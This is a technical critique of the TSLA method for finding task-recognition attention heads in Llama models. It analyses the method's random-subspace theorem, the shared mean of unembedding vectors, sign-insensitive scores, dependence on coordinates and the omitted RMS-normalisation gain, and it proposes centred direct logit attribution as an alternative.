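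### The theorem about random subspaces

Yang and colleagues also support the recognition score with a theorem, which compares the label span with rival subspaces of the same dimension r, where r is the number of labels. It assumes that the label span and the n − 1 rivals are independent random draws, with every r-dimensional subspace equally likely. Let a be a head's output, and let c = ‖Pa‖/‖a‖ be the fraction of its length inside the label span. The probability that the label span captures more of a than any rival does is then at least

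1 − (n − 1) × (1 − I(c²; r/2, (d − r)/2))

where I(x; α, β) is the probability that a quantity with a Beta distribution, with parameters α and β, is at most x.

If we draw d independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and square them, the first r squares' share of the total follows the Beta distribution Beta(r/2, (d − r)/2). The share of a d-dimensional vector's squared length that lies in a random r-dimensional subspace follows the same distribution. With d = 4 and r = 2, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. As d grows with r fixed, nearly all the probability moves close to 0.

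Two labels span a plane, and a random plane captures at least a fraction c of the output's length with probability (1 − c²)^((d − 2)/2), which is (1 − c²)^2047 when d is 4,096. The factor n − 1 comes from the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances.

Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens contains about 8.2 billion pairs. The table gives the bound when all of these pairs are rivals.

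| Fraction of length in the label span (c) | Chance that one random plane captures as much | Lower bound on the probability that the label span wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6% | none |
| 0.10 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | none |
| 0.11 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.88 |
| 0.12 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.999 |

At c = 0.10, the formula gives 1 − 9.6, which is negative, so the bound is uninformative. For TREC's six labels, there are about 6 × 10²⁷ possible sets of six tokens in the vocabulary, and the bound passes 0.99 when c is about 0.19.

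This would be a strong result if the assumptions held, because a head with only 12% of its output's length (1.4% of the squared length) in the label span would single out one pair of labels from billions of possible pairs.

However, the bound depends on c, while TSLA ranks heads by ‖Pa‖. Suppose head A writes a vector of length 5 with a projection norm of 1, and head B writes one of length 40 with a projection norm of 2. Then c is 0.2 for head A, where the bound is practically 1, and 0.05 for head B, where there is no bound. TSLA ranks head B higher. That may be sensible, since a longer projection can change the logits more, but the theorem doesn't support it.

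### Why the spans of real tokens are not random

The spans of token pairs cannot all be independent, because every token belongs to 128,255 pairs. The proof does not need full independence, because a union bound also holds for dependent events. It would be enough for each rival to be uniformly random relative to the label span and the head's output, but real tokens do not meet this condition either.

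Suppose the vectors for "positive", "negative" and "teapot" are orthogonal and have length 1, and a head writes ten times the vector for "positive" plus the vector for "teapot". The span of "positive" and "teapot" captures all of the output's length, while the label span, that of "positive" and "negative", captures 99.5%. Yet at 99.5%, the theorem makes it practically certain that no other pair captures more than the label span.

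The common mean causes the same problem for every pair. Suppose again that all unembedding vectors have length 1 and share only a mean of length 0.4. If a head's output points along the mean, the span of any two tokens captures 28% of its squared length, which gives a c of 0.53. All 8.2 billion pairs therefore tie, although at this c the label span should almost certainly capture more than any other.

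More seriously, the theorem's assumption that subspaces are uniformly random contradicts TSLA's premise that the labels cover related words. Under that assumption, "favourable" would on average have 0.05% of its squared length in the span of "positive" and "negative", so the labels would not cover related words. If the labels do cover related words, some rival spans lie close to the label span, so the subspaces are not uniformly random.

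The projection kernel measures how much two subspaces overlap. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses it to compare attention heads. The kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already used. For two planes, the sum lies between 0 and 2, and it averages about 0.001 for random planes in 4,096 dimensions.

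Suppose the span of "favourable" and "unfavourable" makes an angle of 30° with the label span in both dimensions, which gives a kernel of 1.5. Suppose also that a head has a c of 0.12 for the original labels and that the rest of its output points in a random direction. The span of the new labels then has about a 2% chance of capturing more of the head's output than the original label span does. The theorem gives a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹³.

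Because of the common mean, even unrelated words do not behave like random subspaces. This weakens the theorem as a way to rule out that a head's output falls into the label span by accident. The aim itself is reasonable. One could argue that TSLA only needs to distinguish the label span from the spans of unrelated words, since it should find heads that write equally into the label span and the span of related words.

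Results from Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest caution about random baselines. In GPT-2 small, each weight matrix of a head spans 64 of the model's 768 dimensions. For random subspaces of this size, they predict an average kernel of approximately 5.33, out of a maximum of 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. They compared 16 kinds of pairing between weight matrices, and even the one closest to this prediction had a noticeably different spread. They therefore recommend a baseline built from the observed weights. For TSLA, this would mean projecting a head's output onto the spans of, say, a thousand token pairs matched to the labels, and reporting where the label span ranks among them.

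### Heads that lower the labels or change nothing

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues define task recognition as raising the logits of the labels relative to those of all other tokens. They measure it in hidden states by a margin, the highest label logit minus the highest non-label logit. This margin was strongly negative in the early layers and became positive only in deep ones.

A head's recognition score is a length, not a margin of this kind, so a head that writes a and one that writes −a get the same score. A head can also score highly without changing any probability.

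For example, a vocabulary of four tokens might have the vectors (2, 1, 1) for "positive", (2, −1, 1) for "negative", (2, 1, −1) for "cat" and (2, −1, −1) for "dog". Their mean is (2, 0, 0).

| Head's output | Change in both label logits | Change in both animal logits | Recognition score | Score after centring | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | +2 | +2 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | +1 | −1 | 0.45 | 1 | +1 |
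| (0, 0, −1) | −1 | +1 | 0.45 | 1 | −1 |

The output (1, 0, 0) raises all four logits equally, so it doesn't change the probabilities. Yet its recognition score is twice that of (0, 0, 1), an output that makes the labels more probable. Subtracting the mean from the label vectors before forming their span ("centring") reduces the score of (1, 0, 0) to zero, but (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) still have the same score as each other.

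It is unclear how much of a real head's output is inert in this way. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the output probabilities depend only on differences between unembedding vectors, so an output is completely inert if it is orthogonal to all of these differences. In a large model, the differences probably span the whole space, because there are far more tokens than dimensions, so hardly any output is completely inert. An output along the common mean could still be nearly inert. GPT-2 does have an inert direction, because its final normalisation subtracts the average of a state's entries, which removes anything a head adds equally to all of them.

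Yamagiwa and colleagues found that centring matters when they projected in the opposite direction, from words onto heads. To see which tokens a head in GPT-2 small is associated with, they projected every unembedding vector onto the subspace spanned by the head's weights. The score of token t is

‖P_head (w_t − μ)‖ / ‖w_t − μ‖

where μ is the common mean. Tokens that the model rarely generates tend to have long vectors and are hard to interpret, and dividing by the length stops them from dominating the results. Yamagiwa and colleagues centre the vectors first because this preserves statistical properties that are related to token probabilities. With both steps, one late head matched personal pronouns, another matched "?" and "!", and a third matched many words about politics.

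Only centring can affect TSLA's recognition score, since rescaling the label vectors does not change their span. Yamagiwa and colleagues also warn that their preprocessing may not suit newer models. They based it on the bias term in GPT-2's final normalisation, and many recent models have no such term.

They also point out that a head that matches political words does not necessarily make those words more probable. They looked for such effects in a large collection of web text but could not interpret the results, because most passages were unrelated to the words. Similarly, a large projection in TSLA shows that a head writes into the label span, but not that it makes the labels more probable.

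Llama3-8B gave far fewer label answers when Yang and colleagues ablated its top recognition heads, so together these heads must make label answers more likely. But one of them could still make label answers less likely, with its effect hidden by the others. Yang and colleagues' measure of how well a hidden state aligns with the label span, ‖Ph‖/‖h‖, cannot detect this because it is the same for h and −h.

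The last column of the table shows a simple alternative, a head's average contribution to the label logits minus its average contribution to all logits. This is direct logit attribution with the common mean removed, so it ignores inert outputs and can be positive or negative. It covers only the words on the list, but an experimenter who wants to include "favourable" can add it without assuming that related words share a subspace.

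### Changes of coordinates

A projection norm also depends on lengths and angles, which the logits alone do not determine. Suppose a label has the vector w = (1, 0) and a head writes a = (1, 1). The head adds 1 to the label's logit, and the projection of a onto the line through w has length 1. A change of coordinates can turn the two vectors into w = (1, 2) and a = (−1, 1). The contribution to the logit is still 1, but the projection norm is now 1/√5, or about 0.45.

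Such a change multiplies every head's score by the same factor when there is one label, so the ranking stays the same, but it can change the ranking when there are two. In an earlier example, the labels had the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), and the outputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both had a recognition score of 1. If we double the first coordinate of the label vectors and halve that of the outputs, all contributions to the logits stay the same, but the scores become 0.5 and 1. If we instead halve it for the labels and double it for the outputs, the scores become 2 and 1. The learning score also changes, because it divides by the recognition score. Direct logit attribution gives the same result in all three versions.

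Marconato and colleagues describe exactly how much freedom the predictions leave. Take two models with the same number of dimensions that assign the same probabilities after every text. Suppose that in one of them, the final states span the whole space, and so do the differences between unembedding vectors. Then there is an invertible matrix M such that, for all texts and all tokens s and t,

h = Mh′ and w_t − w_s = (Mᵀ)⁻¹(w′_t − w′_s)

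where the primes mark the other model. This case was already known. Marconato and colleagues extend it to models that have different numbers of dimensions or do not fill their space. For these, a matrix of this kind links only the parts of the vectors that affect predictions, and the other parts can differ in any way.

If no such M can add or remove a property, then either all models with the same predictions have it or none do. Marconato and colleagues prove this, under suitable conditions, for several linear properties. One is that a linear classifier on the model's state after a text can reproduce the model's answer to "Is the text written in English?".

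The same reasoning applies to the span of label words. If the centred vector for "favourable" is an exact combination of those for "positive" and "negative" in one model, the same combination holds in every equivalent model. A group of centred vectors also spans the same number of dimensions in all of them.

But real word vectors are unlikely to lie exactly in such a span, and approximate overlap depends on the choice of coordinates. If the three centred vectors are linearly independent, a suitable M can place any share of the squared length of "favourable" in the label span, from zero to just under 100%. The claim that related words lie *near* a low-dimensional subspace therefore needs a reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

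Marconato and colleagues note that real models are more regular than their theory requires. For example, plots of principal components often show parallel differences between vectors, even though parts of the vectors that do not affect predictions could hide this pattern. They suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may favour some models over others that make the same predictions. The theory is also idealised, because two trained models never make exactly the same predictions.

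### What the final normalisation fixes

The last step before the unembedding matrix is one part of the architecture that restricts the choice of coordinates. The Llama, Qwen and Yi models use RMS normalisation, which divides the final state by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned number, called the gain. We can move the gain into the unembedding matrix by multiplying every w_t by it, entry by entry, without changing the logits. The remaining division gives every final state the same length, √d, so all the states lie on a sphere.

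If an equivalent model has the same architecture, its states lie on the same sphere, so M must map each state to a point on that sphere. Rotations and reflections do this for all points. Any other matrix can do it only for special sets of states. Requiring M to preserve the length of a state h gives one linear equation in the entries of MᵀM. For d = 4,096, this symmetric matrix has about 8.4 million independent entries, so about 8.4 million states in general position are enough to rule out everything except rotations and reflections. Real states may be less varied than this requires, but a model can process far more than 8.4 million different texts.

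Rotations and reflections preserve lengths and angles, and so they preserve projection norms. They could not have produced the example above, in which the length of w rises from 1 to √5. The objection about coordinates is therefore much weaker for models with RMS normalisation.

Even with RMS normalisation, adding the same vector to every unembedding vector leaves all probabilities unchanged but can tilt the label span. Centring removes this freedom, and TSLA does not centre. A well-defined length is also not necessarily the right one to measure. Whitened vectors are just as well defined, whatever the architecture, because the overlaps between them do not change under any invertible M. Whitened and unwhitened vectors can give different values for how much of "favourable" lies in the label span, and the normalisation argument gives no reason to think that the unwhitened value is closer to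 the meaning of the words.

The gain raises a more practical problem. It acts on a head's output before the unembedding matrix does, so the head's direct contribution to the logit of t is

w_t · (g ⊙ a) / s

where g is the gain, ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication and s is the root mean square of the entries of the final state. Yang and colleagues' formulas use w_t and a without g or s. Suppose the gain is (3, 1) and a label has the vector (1, 1). Before division by s, a head that writes (1, 0) contributes 3 to the label's logit and a head that writes (0, 2) contributes 2. Without the gain, the contributions would appear to be 1 and 2, which reverses their order. The omission does little harm if the gain is nearly the same for all entries.

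Leaving out s cannot change the ranking of heads within one prompt, because all the heads share the same s. But Yang and colleagues add up each head's scores over 50 prompts, so prompts whose final states have large norms get too much weight.

One can multiply either the head's output or the label vectors by the gain before projecting the output onto the span of the label vectors. Both choices give the same logits, but the projection norms can differ. Rescaling the label vectors fits the normalisation argument better, because all final states have the same length only under that choice.

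Yamagiwa and colleagues apply GPT-2's final normalisation to a head's weights before projecting words onto them. They also report that such details can affect the composition score, an older measure of how strongly one head's output feeds into another. That score changed substantially when they rewrote GPT-2 small's weights in a way that leaves the model's output unchanged. One could easily run a similar check on TSLA by recomputing the scores with the gain included and the common mean removed, then counting how many of the top 3% of heads stay on the list.
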